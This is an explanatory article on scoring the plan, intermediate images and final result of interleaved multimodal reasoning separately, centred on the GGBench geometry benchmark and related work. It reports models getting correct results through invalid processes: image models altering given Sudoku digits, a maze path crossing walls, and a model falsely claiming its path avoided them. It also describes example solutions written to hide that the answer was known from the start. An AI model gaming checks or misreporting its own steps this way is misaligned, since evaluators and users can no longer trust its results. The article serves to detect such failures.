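# Stage-wise evaluation of interleaved reasoning in multimodal models: scoring the plan, the intermediate steps and the final result separately

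## What is interleaved reasoning, and what are its three stages?

In interleaved reasoning, an AI model solves a problem by alternating between written steps and images that it generates or edits. Given a geometry problem, the model might write what it is about to draw, draw it, write the next instruction, and keep adding to the drawing until the figure is complete. Most benchmarks score only the final result, which is called outcome-only scoring. Stage-wise evaluation separately scores the plan the model writes, the intermediate steps it shows, and the final result.

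The method is recent and its names vary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking*, call it interleaved thinking. *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process* (2026) uses "text-image-text chain of thought", after chain of thought, the older technique in which a language model writes out its steps before answering. The motive is that some facts about a problem are easier to draw than to describe. For example, text can list the walls of a maze, but a route is easier to check on a picture.

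Li and colleagues write an interleaved response with k images as the sequence

(t₁, v₁, t₂, v₂, …, vₖ, tₖ₊₁)

where each t is a piece of text and each v a generated image. The model produces every item on the basis of all the items before it. In a typical piece of text it reads the current state of the problem off the last image, works out the next move, and writes a drawing instruction for the next image.

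### Unified multimodal models

Only a unified multimodal model, one model that both interprets and generates text and images, can reason this way on its own. An example is BAGEL, an open model that several research groups have built on.

Other kinds of system cover only part of this. A vision-language model takes in images and text but outputs only text, so it can describe a diagram but not draw on it. A pure image generator turns a prompt into a picture, usually in a single pass. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* that this is a handicap, because the generator has to settle the entire scene before there is any draft to inspect. In their example, a request for a bear hovering above a spoon can produce a bear standing beside one.

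A language model can also produce a figure indirectly, by writing code that a drawing program renders. In geometry, this program is often GeoGebra, which is free and draws exact figures from typed commands. The lines land exactly where the code puts them, but *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) notes that the approach depends on code that is accurate and runs. One bad command can prevent the program from producing a figure. Code-writing models still produce a plan, a series of figures and an end result, so a benchmark can score them alongside unified models. *GGBench* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does this with geometric constructions.

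Unified models differ considerably in their internal design. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts them by how they make images. Some represent a picture as tokens, discrete units like those language models use for text, and predict them one at a time. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, either within the network that handles the text or in a separate network that works from a language model's output. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) sorts them by training, and its least integrated category, the "agentic" system, is a language model that calls a separate image generator. Such a system consists of two models, and the benchmark's analysis treats it separately. A grader who sees only the sequence of text and images may be unable to tell which kind of system produced it.

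### A worked example

The task is to use a straightedge and compass to construct a regular pentagon inside a given circle with centre O and a point A on it. Wei and colleagues use this problem as their opening illustration and print the first, fourth and fifth steps of a solution. The second and third steps below follow the version on NRICH, a mathematics teaching site, with the letters changed to match.

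| Stage | What the model writes | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | "Draw a radius OP at right angles to OA. Use it to find a point Q so that AQ is the side of the pentagon. Mark off that length around the circle and join the marks." | No image yet |
| Intermediate process | Draw the line OA and the perpendicular to it through O. Label one of the points where the perpendicular meets the circle P. | Image 1: the circle with two lines crossing at its centre |
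| Intermediate process | Mark M, the midpoint of OP. | Image 2: the same figure with M added |
| Intermediate process | Draw the circle with centre M that passes through A. Where it cuts the line OP inside the original circle, mark Q. | Image 3: a second circle, and Q on the far side of O from P |
| Intermediate process | Draw the circle with centre A and radius AQ. Label its crossings with the original circle B and E. | Image 4: a third circle, and three of the five vertices |
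| Final result | With the same radius, mark C from B and D from E. Join A, B, C, D and E in order. | Image 5: the finished pentagon |

The construction works because AQ has the length of the pentagon's side. Let the original circle have radius 1. Triangle OMA has a right angle at O and short sides of 1/2 and 1, so MA = √5/2 ≈ 1.118. MQ has the same length, so OQ = MQ − 1/2 ≈ 0.618. Then AQ = √(1 + 0.618²) ≈ 1.176, which equals 2 sin 36°, the side of a regular pentagon in a circle of radius 1.

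The circle around M also cuts the line OP at another point, outside the original circle. Suppose the model labels that point Q by mistake. The compass opening is now about 1.902, the length of the pentagon's diagonal, so the last two steps produce a five-pointed star even though the model carries them out correctly. A reader can see from image 5 that something went wrong, but needs image 3 to find the mistake.

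### What each stage consists of

In the planning stage, the model writes out the steps it will take. Graders score this plan as text, regardless of how well the model draws. They can check whether the steps are in a workable order, whether any are missing, and whether a careful person who followed them would end up with a pentagon.

The intermediate process is what the model produces between the plan and the final result. In this case it consists of images, but it can also be frames in a generated video or further steps of text. A grader can check whether each image follows its instruction and keeps what was in the previous image while adding the new element. A required state that the model never shows is a skipped step. For example, if the response jumped from image 1 to image 4, a compass opening of exactly the right size would appear with no sign of where it came from.

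Zhang and colleagues point out that unfinished images are hard to judge because the model may have wrongly left out a missing object or may not have drawn it yet. For example, the absence of B and E is correct in image 2 but an error in image 4.

The final result is the last image, end state or answer, and graders score it regardless of how the model reached it. For the pentagon, they need only image 5, which shows five points on the circle and five equal sides.

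The boundary between plan and process is often less clear than it looks in the table. In the sequence Li and colleagues describe, the model writes each instruction just before the matching image, so the plan is spread across the whole response. Wei and colleagues score the written construction steps as the plan and a panel of the images as the process, so their stages divide a response by medium as much as by time.

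A maze problem from Li and colleagues shows how far the parts can drift from one another. The model planned a series of moves: two steps left, four down, four up and so on. The image it then generated showed a path that did not follow those moves and ran through walls. In its closing text the model stated that the path reached the goal without hitting any. Here the list of moves is the plan, the drawn path is the intermediate process and the closing claim is the final result, and the drawing fits neither of the other two. (How far models make use of the images they draw is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

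These stages describe what a response contains, but the visible steps may not be the computation that produced the answer. The way developers train these models gives a reason for caution. For *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026), a separate vision-language model wrote the example solutions that a student model then learned to imitate. The writer model was given the correct answer and the finished reasoning images, and was told not to reveal the answer before the last block of text or mention that the images came from outside. The resulting text reads like a gradual search for a solution, even though the writer model had the answer from the start. Li and colleagues built their training data similarly, using a rule-based program to solve the puzzles and generate the steps, and a language model to reword them.

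A model trained on such examples may still depend on its own steps, since each item in the sequence feeds into the next. But it would have learned to write in this style either way, so an orderly sequence of text and images doesn't show whether the model depended on those steps. A stage score measures only the quality of the steps the model displays.

### Reference solutions, rubrics and judges

A reference solution is a set of checked steps and the end state they lead to, which graders compare with a response. For the pentagon, it would consist of the instructions and images in the table. In GGBench it also includes GeoGebra code, from which anyone can redraw the figure exactly. For a maze, a program can work out the reference. A reference makes unfinished images much less ambiguous because it lists what should be present at each step. However, it is seldom the only correct solution. Another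 classical construction of the pentagon starts from the same midpoint M but bisects the angle OMA instead of drawing a circle around M, so it produces different images on the way to the same pentagon. Wei and colleagues therefore tell their grader to accept equivalent strategies in the written steps.

A rubric is a written scale that defines what each mark means. GGBench's rubric for plans runs from 1 to 5. A plan earns 5 if it is complete, rigorous and equivalent to the reference, 3 if it covers most of the key points with notable omissions or errors, and 1 if nobody could reproduce the construction from it. A good rubric also lists what to ignore, which for a geometric drawing includes colour, line width and normally the figure's orientation. Without such a list, two graders could see the same faults in a drawing and still give it different marks.

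A VLM judge is a vision-language model that takes the problem, the response, the rubric and usually the reference solution, and outputs a mark. GGBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4o in this role. Benchmark designers use such judges because human grading is slow and simple automatic comparison works badly on drawings. Pixel-by-pixel comparison gives a low score to a correct pentagon drawn at a different angle from the reference, and a near-perfect score to a drawing in which a line just misses the circle it should touch. Wei and colleagues found only a weak correlation between pixel-based measures and geometric validity. Judge models can also make mistakes, so their marks need to be checked against those of human experts.

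### Other meanings of "interleaved"

Researchers also use "interleaved" to describe a kind of input. *OpenING* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) names DeepMind's Flamingo as the first multimodal language model to process interleaved images and text. A user of such a model might supply four photographs with captions between them and ask which two show the same building. The model answers in text without generating an image, so there is no visual process to score, even if the question requires comparing the photographs repeatedly.

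A third usage, interleaved generation, is closer to interleaved reasoning because the model does generate images. However, these images are part of the final product, such as a recipe with a picture for each step or an illustrated travel guide. They are for the reader, and the model does not need them to work anything out. The distinction is not sharp, since the third picture in a recipe ought to follow from the second. The first sizeable benchmarks of interleaved output tested this kind of illustrated answer.

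### Early benchmarks of interleaved output

OpenING (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) contains 5,400 examples across 56 everyday tasks such as travel guides, design and brainstorming. InterleavedBench, one of its predecessors, had 815 examples across 10 tasks. In OpenING, judges compare two anonymous responses to the same prompt and pick a winner using seven criteria: correctness, coherence between image and text, consistency across steps, content quality, fit with human preferences, completeness and richness. Zhou and colleagues chose pairwise comparison over numerical scores because they considered its results more stable. They also trained a judge model, IntJudge, which agreed with human judgments 82.42% of the time.

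Each system received a win rate. In the human comparisons, answers prepared by people won about 83% of the time, and a pipeline combining GPT-4o with the image generator DALL-E 3 won about 78%. SEED-X and Anole, the best unified models, won about 52%. Voters considered correctness but judged each response as a whole, so a low win rate doesn't show which step went wrong.

*Interleaved Scene Graphs for Interleaved Text-and-Image Generation Assessment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made it partly possible to locate errors. Its benchmark, ISG-Bench, has 1,150 samples with reference answers. It uses a graph of the relationships between blocks of text and images to score a response at four levels: the whole response, its structure, its individual blocks, and single images. Unified models did poorly. Systems that combined separate language and image models scored 111% higher on the whole response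 but were still weak on blocks and images. The benchmark still evaluated illustrated answers, scoring their accuracy and how well their text and images fitted together.

Benchmarks began to score reasoning steps in their own right in 2025. *Uni-MMMU* (2025), released in October, listed "dual" evaluation of process and result among the features that distinguish it from earlier benchmarks, and GGBench added a separate score for the plan in November. OpenING is still in use: *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), which describes a unified model, reports results on it as well as on Uni-MMMU and other tests of reasoning through generated images. The model scored higher on OpenING than the proprietary pipelines in the comparison, whereas in 2024 systems of that kind had beaten unified models on the benchmark.

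## Why can a correct final result hide failed reasoning?

A model can reach a correct final result without following a valid process, and it can also get the result wrong despite following one. The table below sorts responses by whether the process is valid and whether the final result is correct, using the pentagon construction as the example. Each letter is the number of tasks in that cell, out of N in total.

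| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid process | *a*: the model finds Q, sets the compass to AQ and draws a regular pentagon | *c*: the model does the same, but its last line misses vertex D |
| Invalid process | *b*: the model never finds Q, yet five evenly spaced points appear on the circle | *d*: the model takes the wrong point for Q and draws a star |

Outcome-only accuracy, (a + b) / N, counts a correct final result as a success whether the process was valid (a) or invalid (b). The outcome-hacking rate, b / N, is the share of all N tasks on which the model reaches a correct final result through an invalid process. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 tasks right, the first with a valid process in 55 of those cases and the second in 25. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but their outcome-hacking rates are 5% and 35%.

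Published figures often use a different denominator. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the share of right answers that come with at least one wrong step, b / (a + b). Multiplying this share by the accuracy gives the outcome-hacking rate. One language model in the paper had wrong steps behind 19.8% of its right answers and an accuracy of 76.5%, so its outcome-hacking rate was about 15%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the right answers from three small language models. A model that is seldom right could have a share that high and still have a low outcome-hacking rate.

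Another common method is subtraction. *VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) takes a video model's accuracy judged on the last frame and subtracts its accuracy judged on the whole video. In a pilot test, the difference was 36 points for one model and 46 for another. This difference equals b / N if the whole-video figure counts only videos with both a valid process and a correct result. If it counted every video with a valid process, the difference would be (b − c) / N, and wrong results from valid processes would partly cancel out correct results from invalid ones. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) has this problem because its "reasoning gap" is the average score for static outcomes minus the average score for the process, so a gap near zero could still hide a lot of outcome-hacking.

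### Right answers without valid reasoning

The simplest way for a model to land in cell b is to guess. A model that can solve 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random will score 40 + 60/4 = 55% on average. If some answers are more common than others, a model can also score fairly well by always giving the most common one. On the spatial and physical questions in *Geometric Parrots* (2026), four models scored within thirteen points of what they would have scored by always giving the same answer.

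Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed the *MMReason* benchmark to reduce both guessing and memorization. It tests vision-language models on questions with images from six disciplines. In one of their examples from older benchmarks, a model reached a wrong number and then picked the right option anyway. They also removed the options from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 40.8%, and that of the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B from 58.2% to 37.8%. The drop is better read as a rough upper limit on how much accuracy came from guessing, because options can also help a solver legitimately, for instance by showing the expected unit or exposing an arithmetic slip. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the models have not truly learned to reason.

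Recall of a leaked question is harder to detect. When Yao and colleagues deleted the options from one question, a model still answered with the correct option, which suggests that the question was in its training data. They collected 2,941 open-ended questions with single clear answers, 2,185 from existing benchmarks and 756 new. To remove leaked questions, they gave four models the text without the images, in two rounds, and dropped every question that any of the models answered correctly, which left 1,384.

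GPT-4o's text-only accuracy fell from 13.4% to 0.78% after filtering, but the filter more or less guaranteed this because GPT-4o was one of the four models it used. The filter also misses questions whose answers a model recalls only when it sees a familiar image, and it can't separate leaked questions from questions that never needed an image.

On the remaining questions, GPT-4o had the highest final accuracy of the 13 models tested, at 25.7%. MMReason also scores intermediate steps. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, splits each response into steps and compares them with a reference solution, giving half credit for steps it can't verify. GPT-4o's own responses averaged 42.1% on this measure. This isn't the percentage of its solutions that were valid, because the score averages over single steps and a response with one fatal error can still earn most of the credit. The two averages therefore don't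 provide enough information to fill in the fourfold table.

Questions that models can answer from the text alone are very common. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) audited 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and removed 40.7% of them for this reason. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave four frontier models questions from six benchmarks without the images and without mentioning that they were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, and often described details of images that did not exist. *Mirage* also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a judge who read only the written steps could have passed those too.

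Answering from the text can be valid, however. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, includes questions whose text states most of the decisive conditions, with the image only as support. A model that reasons correctly from those conditions has a valid process. The process is invalid if the model cites features of an image it never used, or if the wording reveals the answer.

Image generators can also copy how solved examples usually look. For example, a regular pentagon in a circle is a familiar figure, so a model could draw one without working through the construction. A similar shortcut is possible in Sudoku, where a grid with no repeated digits looks solved even if the model has changed the given digits. *MMGR* (2025) found that GPT-image-1.5 altered the given digits at rates of 60–81% on 4×4 puzzles and still had meaningful overall success. A check of the final image therefore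 has to cover the given digits as well as the rules.

Careful question-writing can prevent many correct answers that don't depend on the images or videos. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the media removed, and the model's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It passed only four tasks on all three attempts, and the successes were mostly on two-way questions, at about the rate expected from chance. On one of them, which asked which side of a player a puck passed, the model was right without the media and wrong on all three attempts with it.

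*Seek-and-Solve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict score to catch lucky guesses. A model must give the right answer and mention at least one of the right visual clues in its written reasoning. This rules out guesses that mention nothing relevant in the image, but one matching clue is a weak test of a whole chain of reasoning.

### Wrong results after sound reasoning

Cell c gets less attention. In *GenPuzzle*, Zhao, Song and Wang (2026) ask image generators to draw the solution to a puzzle. They point out that an image may be wrong because the model worked out a legal board-game move but redrew unrelated pieces, or because it kept the board intact but made an illegal move. On matchstick puzzles, a single illegible digit or extra stick reduces the score from 100 to 0. The best of three generators averaged 40.57 out of 100 across all the puzzles. Each response is one image with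 no intermediate steps, so a grader can only infer from the picture whether the model had found the solution.

Drawing errors add up quickly in a long sequence. If a model always plans correctly but gets 5% of its drawings wrong, and any wrong drawing makes the final result wrong, it will complete a five-image construction correctly about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a ten-image one about 60% of the time. Strictly, only an error in the last image belongs in cell c, because an earlier one also makes the intermediate process invalid. A separate score for the plan would still show that the plan was correct.

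Outcome-only scoring gives the same zero to this model and to one that can't work out how to construct a pentagon, so a developer can't tell whether to improve the model's reasoning or its drawing.

What falls into cell c also depends on how much of the process a grader checks. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) judge whether the steps where a vision-language model reads from an image are faithful to that image. In one of their examples, the model describes the image correctly but then reasons to a wrong answer. They count this chain as visually faithful, but a grader who also checked the logic would put it in cell d.

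Some apparent failures come from the benchmark itself. Yuan and colleagues found 695 questions that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. On manual review, 27.8% had defects such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question. A wrong key can put a fully correct response in cell c.

### Outcome and process supervision in text

Researchers first studied this distinction closely in written mathematics, while comparing ways to train models. Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on grade-school word problems. A model trained on final answers and a model trained to imitate human solutions had almost the same error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But 19.8% of the first model's right answers came from solutions with wrong steps, compared with 11.4% of the second's.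 The ranges around both figures are wide because raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. In one solution, a model calculated that a man uses 6 face masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and arrived at the correct total of 12 for two days.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems. They collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and trained a reward model, which scores solutions, to predict whether each step is correct. When this model picked the best of many candidate solutions, its choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 more recent exam questions, the figure was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers noted that automatic answer checking wrongly rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Their own test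 can also count such solutions as successes, because it grades the chosen solution only by its final answer.

Later work turned the idea into an evaluation method. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) uses language models to check whether each step of a mathematical solution follows from the problem and the steps before it. Uppaal and colleagues applied step-level judgments to reasoning about images, and VIPER applied them to generated video. Generated steps can also mislead a grader. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a coherent but unsupported intermediate video can make a later answer look well grounded.

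### The case for scoring only results

Uesato and colleagues also found evidence for outcome scoring. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing correct steps was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They caution that the finding may not carry over to other subjects, partly because wrong steps in mathematics seldom lead to right answers. Where that is true, a correct answer is good evidence that the steps are also correct.

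Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to achieve the same thing in *V-ReasonBench* through their choice of tasks. The benchmark has 326 problems in 13 tasks for video models and scores only the last frame. In early trials, they saw outcome-hacking. A mouse in a maze reached the cheese by going through walls, and a Newton's cradle ended in the correct position although its balls had moved in impossible ways. They therefore preferred "end-state-verifiable" tasks, in which any process error must also spoil the final state. On such tasks b is zero, and outcome-only accuracy equals a / N.

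There are good practical reasons to score only the final result. Labelling every intermediate step is expensive, and VLM judges can misread the order of events or report steps that aren't there. V-ReasonBench's automatic verdicts matched human ones 97.09% of the time, but the humans also judged only the final frame, so this agreement doesn't show whether the process was correct.

*Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) generates mazes with exactly one route between any two positions. If a model draws its whole route as a line that stays visible, a checker can see in the last frame whether the line crosses a wall. The checker must also confirm that the walls are where they were at the start, since a model could erase one. But in these mazes a green circle marks the current position and a red flag marks the goal. If the circle moves without leaving a trail,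 the last frame shows only a circle at the flag, whether or not it went through a wall.

Most of V-ReasonBench's tasks resemble the second case. Of the 13, only Color Connection, in which the model draws curves between matching circles, leaves a route in the last frame. For arithmetic the checker reads the numbers, and for code it reads the program's output. In tic-tac-toe, the answer is one mark in one cell. Each model gets five attempts at a problem and needs only one success, so random choice among three empty cells would pass about 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵). Sora-2's 90% on this task, the highest score, is therefore hard to interpret. Two other models scored 3.33%, well below chance, and the published examples show both redrawing the board as a different scene.

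A deeper argument against scoring frames as reasoning steps is that models may not reason frame by frame. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that diffusion video models do most of their reasoning across successive rounds of noise removal, each of which works on the whole video. Early rounds can show several possible paths at once, and later rounds discard all but one. An invalid frame is therefore poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, though it is still a fault in the response if the task was to show a legal route.

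Whether scoring the final result is enough therefore depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. They give education as an example where the steps themselves may matter. The steps also matter in a straightedge-and-compass problem, where the solver must show how to construct a regular pentagon and the finished picture is only part of the answer.

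## How does GGBench score planning, process and result separately?

Wei and colleagues posted GGBench, their benchmark of geometric constructions, on 14 November 2025 and revised it in January 2026, so its original scores are for models from late 2025 or earlier.

### Building the problem set

Wei and colleagues first collected public geometry problems from the web. GPT-5 labelled each one "true" or "false" for whether it would work as a construction task. A problem passed if it involved definite geometric objects, led to something a solver could draw, and had one solution or a finite number of them. Human annotators then removed problems whose diagrams contradicted the text or had no geometric content.

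GPT-5 rewrote the remaining problems so that each states what is given and what to construct, without revealing the method. It also assigned each problem a difficulty level and wrote GeoGebra code that draws only the given objects. It then solved the problems, writing an instruction, a geometric justification and a block of code for each step. Running the code produced the images. The process yielded about 10,000 drafts. A language model rejected drafts with code that didn't run, inconsistent steps or a wrong figure, and human experts reviewed the rest, keeping 1,411 problems.

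More than half of the problems (798) are straightedge-and-compass constructions like the pentagon. Another 426 involve transformations such as rotation, and 187 are analytic constructions, which rely more on coordinates and algebra. Overall, 298 problems are easy, 816 are medium and 297 are hard. One easy problem is to draw two chords in a circle, each parallel to one of two given diameters. A medium one is to rotate part of a pentagon by 60° and find where a new side crosses an old one. A hard one is to turn a square inside a circle into an octagon, and then into a 16-sided polygon, by bisecting angles. The reference solutions contain 7,165 images, with three to seven per problem and most often five.

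### What the executable code adds

The GeoGebra code in each reference solution makes the geometry exact. In the pentagon example, the third step could be `k = Circle(M, A)` followed by `Q = Intersect(k, lineOP, 1)`. The first command defines k as the circle centered at M through A, so it can't miss A slightly, as a drawn circle might. The second defines Q as a point where the circle meets the line. Anyone can also move the starting points or use GeoGebra to measure a length.

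Code also allows tests that don't depend on how well a judge reads an image. GeoGebra has commands that test whether three points lie on one line, two lines are perpendicular or a line touches a circle, and return true or false. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning*, used such commands to check figures in a related benchmark and to train a model.

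GGBench's stage scores don't use the reference code. Wei and colleagues describe this code as a deterministic way to verify any figure, but they score the final image by having GPT-4o compare it with a reference image. Their separate code results measure whether a program runs and how closely its text resembles the reference program.

A program that runs can still draw the wrong figure. The 1 at the end of the `Intersect` command selects one of the two points where the circle meets the line. With the wrong number there, the program would still run, but it would draw the five-pointed star instead of the pentagon.

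### The rubrics for the three stages

For the planning score, called VLM-T, the judge sees the problem, the reference steps and the model's steps. It checks whether the model's steps are complete, describe the key operations correctly and respect the geometric constraints. On the five-point scale, a plan can score 4 with small omissions that wouldn't stop someone from reproducing the figure, while a 2 means many logical flaws or incoherent reasoning. The paper's main text describes three separate ratings for the plan, but the prompt in its appendix has the judge give a single number.

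To compute the process score (VLM-I-Mid), Wei and colleagues join the intermediate images into one long picture in chronological order. The judge rates this picture for step accuracy and process consistency, and the score is the mean of the two ratings, converted to a scale with a maximum of 100. The result score (VLM-I-Res) comes from a single rating of the last image.

| Rating | What the judge compares | Mark of 5 | Mark of 3 | Mark of 1 |
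|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step accuracy | Each image with the instruction for that step | Names, positions and relations all match | The main structure is right, with more than one minor error | The structure is wrong, or naming errors make a required point or line impossible to identify |
| Process consistency | Each image with the one before it | Every image keeps the earlier figure and adds to it correctly | Construction marks are missing, the logic skips, or steps are out of order | The images look unrelated, there is only one, or error messages replace some of them |
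| Final result | The last image with the reference image | Elements and relations agree closely | The elements are complete, with several minor errors | Key elements are missing, or the image is unusable |

"Step accuracy" here is a mark out of five. In other benchmarks, the term usually means the share of steps that are correct.

The process consistency rating penalizes skipped steps. Suppose a model jumps from image 1 of the pentagon to image 4, and both images match their instructions. It might get 5 for step accuracy and 3 for process consistency. The mean is 4, so if each rating point is worth 20, the process score is 80 instead of 100. The overall score falls by only 10 points, because the process score makes up half of it.

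The judge rates the process without seeing the reference solution. If a model wrote instructions to use the crossing point outside the circle and its images followed them, the images would match the text and build on one another all the way to a star. Under the consistency rubric, each new construction should be correct, but the judge has to work out what is correct on its own. A high process score therefore mainly shows that the images follow the model's own instructions in an orderly way.

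The result score, conversely, includes part of the process. Its rubric lists auxiliary circles among the key elements, and models are instructed to leave their construction lines visible. A perfect pentagon could therefore get a low score if it lacks those lines, or if it was drawn by the angle-bisecting method, whose construction lines differ from the reference. The planning rubric explicitly accepts equivalent strategies, but the image rubric has no such rule for construction methods and ignores only differences in style, position, scale and rotation.

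### The overall score

The overall score, VLM-I, is the mean of the process and result scores:

VLM-I = (VLM-I-Mid + VLM-I-Res) / 2

Nano Banana, an image model from Google, scored 44.83 for process and 22.81 for result, so its overall score is the average of the two, 33.82. For models that produce only a final image, the overall score is the result score.

The overall score does not include planning. Nano Banana scored 58.54 on planning, and an equal average of all three stages would have given it an overall score of 42.06. The same average would have raised GPT-4o from 14.43 to 29.53. The overall score therefore ranks models by their drawings, and the planning scores appear in a separate column.

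### Two tracks and their results

GGBench has two tracks. In the first, models generate images directly from the problem. Wei and colleagues call all of these unified multimodal models, although two of them, Qwen-Image and Seedream 4.0, produced only a final image. In the second track, language models write a plan and then GeoGebra code, which GeoGebra turns into images. Some models in this track, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, work only with text.

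The scores below date from late 2025. The last column shows how often a model's code ran on the first attempt.

| Model | Planning | Process | Result | Overall | Code runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Direct image generation* | | | | | |
| Qwen-Image | – | – | 22.75 | 22.75 | – |
| Seedream 4.0 | – | – | 24.45 | 24.45 | – |
| Janus | 33.85 | 21.69 | 19.76 | 20.73 | – |
| BAGEL | 23.07 | 21.84 | 19.99 | 20.91 | – |
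| Nano Banana | 58.54 | 44.83 | 22.81 | 33.82 | – |
| *Plan, code, render* | | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 59.73 | 26.19 | 2.66 | 14.43 | 7.87 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.32 | 25.63 | 5.02 | 15.33 | 14.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.65 | 39.30 | 12.97 | 26.13 | 34.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.50 | 37.41 | 15.80 | 26.61 | 32.67 |
| GPT-4 | 55.66 | 50.99 | 15.10 | 33.04 | 50.53 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.40 | 49.55 | 23.94 | 36.74 | 69.31 |
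| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.16 | 62.42 | 20.48 | 41.45 | 54.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.24 | 73.13 | 26.41 | 49.77 | 70.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.19 | 77.92 | 30.29 | 54.11 | 75.34 |
| GPT-5 | 62.01 | 76.79 | 37.36 | 57.08 | 79.02 |

GPT-5 has the highest overall score at 57.08, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores slightly higher on process. The abstract of Wei and colleagues' CVPR 2026 version describes a large gap between direct image generation and construction through code.

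The code-writing models have similar planning scores, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 38.50. GPT-4o scores 59.73 on planning, about two points below GPT-5's 62.01, but its result score is 2.66 against GPT-5's 37.36. Scoring only the result would have made GPT-4o look unable to plan a construction, when its main difficulty was writing code that GeoGebra could run.

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 73.13 for process and 26.41 for result. Under the rubrics, this gap could have several causes. The model may have drawn well until the last step and then made a mistake, its images may have faithfully followed a wrong plan, or its final drawing may have been correct but lacked the auxiliary lines in the reference. Programs that didn't run also lowered the average. It's impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each factor contributed.

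Wei and colleagues also break the scores down by problem type and difficulty. Straightedge-and-compass problems were easiest for most models. GPT-5 scored 72.54 on them but 51.90 on analytic constructions, and it scored 72.70 on easy problems and 66.77 on hard ones. These figures don't fit the main table, where GPT-5's overall average is 57.08. To produce that average, its score on medium problems would have to be about 48, far below its score on hard ones. The breakdowns probably use a different calculation or a different set of responses, so they are better for comparing types of problem than for judging how well a model did.

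### Does the scale start at 0 or 20?

Janus and BAGEL have result scores of 19.76 and 19.99, which could mean a little success or none, depending on how GGBench converts ratings to scores. Wei and colleagues say they rescale ratings of 1 to 5 to the range from 0 to 100, but they don't give the formula. They could, for example, subtract 1 and multiply by 25, which turns the lowest rating into 0, or just multiply by 20, which turns it into 20.

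The evidence favours multiplying by 20. If BAGEL received the lowest rating on 1,410 problems and zero on one, its average would be 1,410 × 20 / 1,411 = 19.99, the published figure. Other combinations of ratings could give the same average, but the category scores provide a second check. Only 30 problems involve a locus, the set of all points that meet some condition, so multiplying a model's average in that category by 30 gives its total. For example, an average of 21.833 gives a total of 655.

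With a multiplier of 20, a response's overall score is five times the sum of its two process ratings plus ten times its result rating, so it is always a multiple of 5. With the other formula, it would be a multiple of 6.25. The locus totals are multiples of 5, and most are not multiples of 6.25. The same holds for the 92 measurement problems. The mismatch between the breakdowns and the main table doesn't affect this check much, because the check depends on the spacing between possible scores, not on the averages.

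If every response is rated at least 1 and ratings are multiplied by 20, no average can fall below 20. GPT-4o's result score is 2.66, so many of its responses must have scored zero, probably because its code usually failed to run and produced no image. This zero for failed code is inferred from the published scores, and it conflicts with the written rubric, which gives a missing or unreadable image a 1, which would be worth 20 points.

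The inference also explains much of the spread in result scores among the code-writing models. If every failed program scored zero, dividing a model's result score by the share of its programs that ran gives the average score of the programs that ran. This average is about 34 for GPT-4o (2.66 / 0.0787) and 38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 (26.41 / 0.7009). Eight of the ten models fall between about 30 and 40, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reach 47 and 48. On this reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro's result score is low mostly because its code seldom ran. The comparison is rough because programs may run more often on easier problems.

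Result scores are least reliable for comparing models across the two tracks. A direct image generator that draws something irrelevant gets 20 points, while a code-writing model whose program has one bad command apparently gets none. This is why Janus has a higher result score than five of the ten code-writing models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4, even though hardly any of its drawings are successful.

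If failed programs got 20 points, as the rubric implies, GPT-4o's result score would rise from 2.66 to about 21, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 15.80 to 29 and GPT-5's from 37.36 to about 42. In the published table, only three of the ten code-writing models have a higher result score than Seedream 4.0, the best direct image generator there. Eight would if every model had the same minimum score. The published scores therefore probably understate the advantage of writing code, at least for the final drawing.

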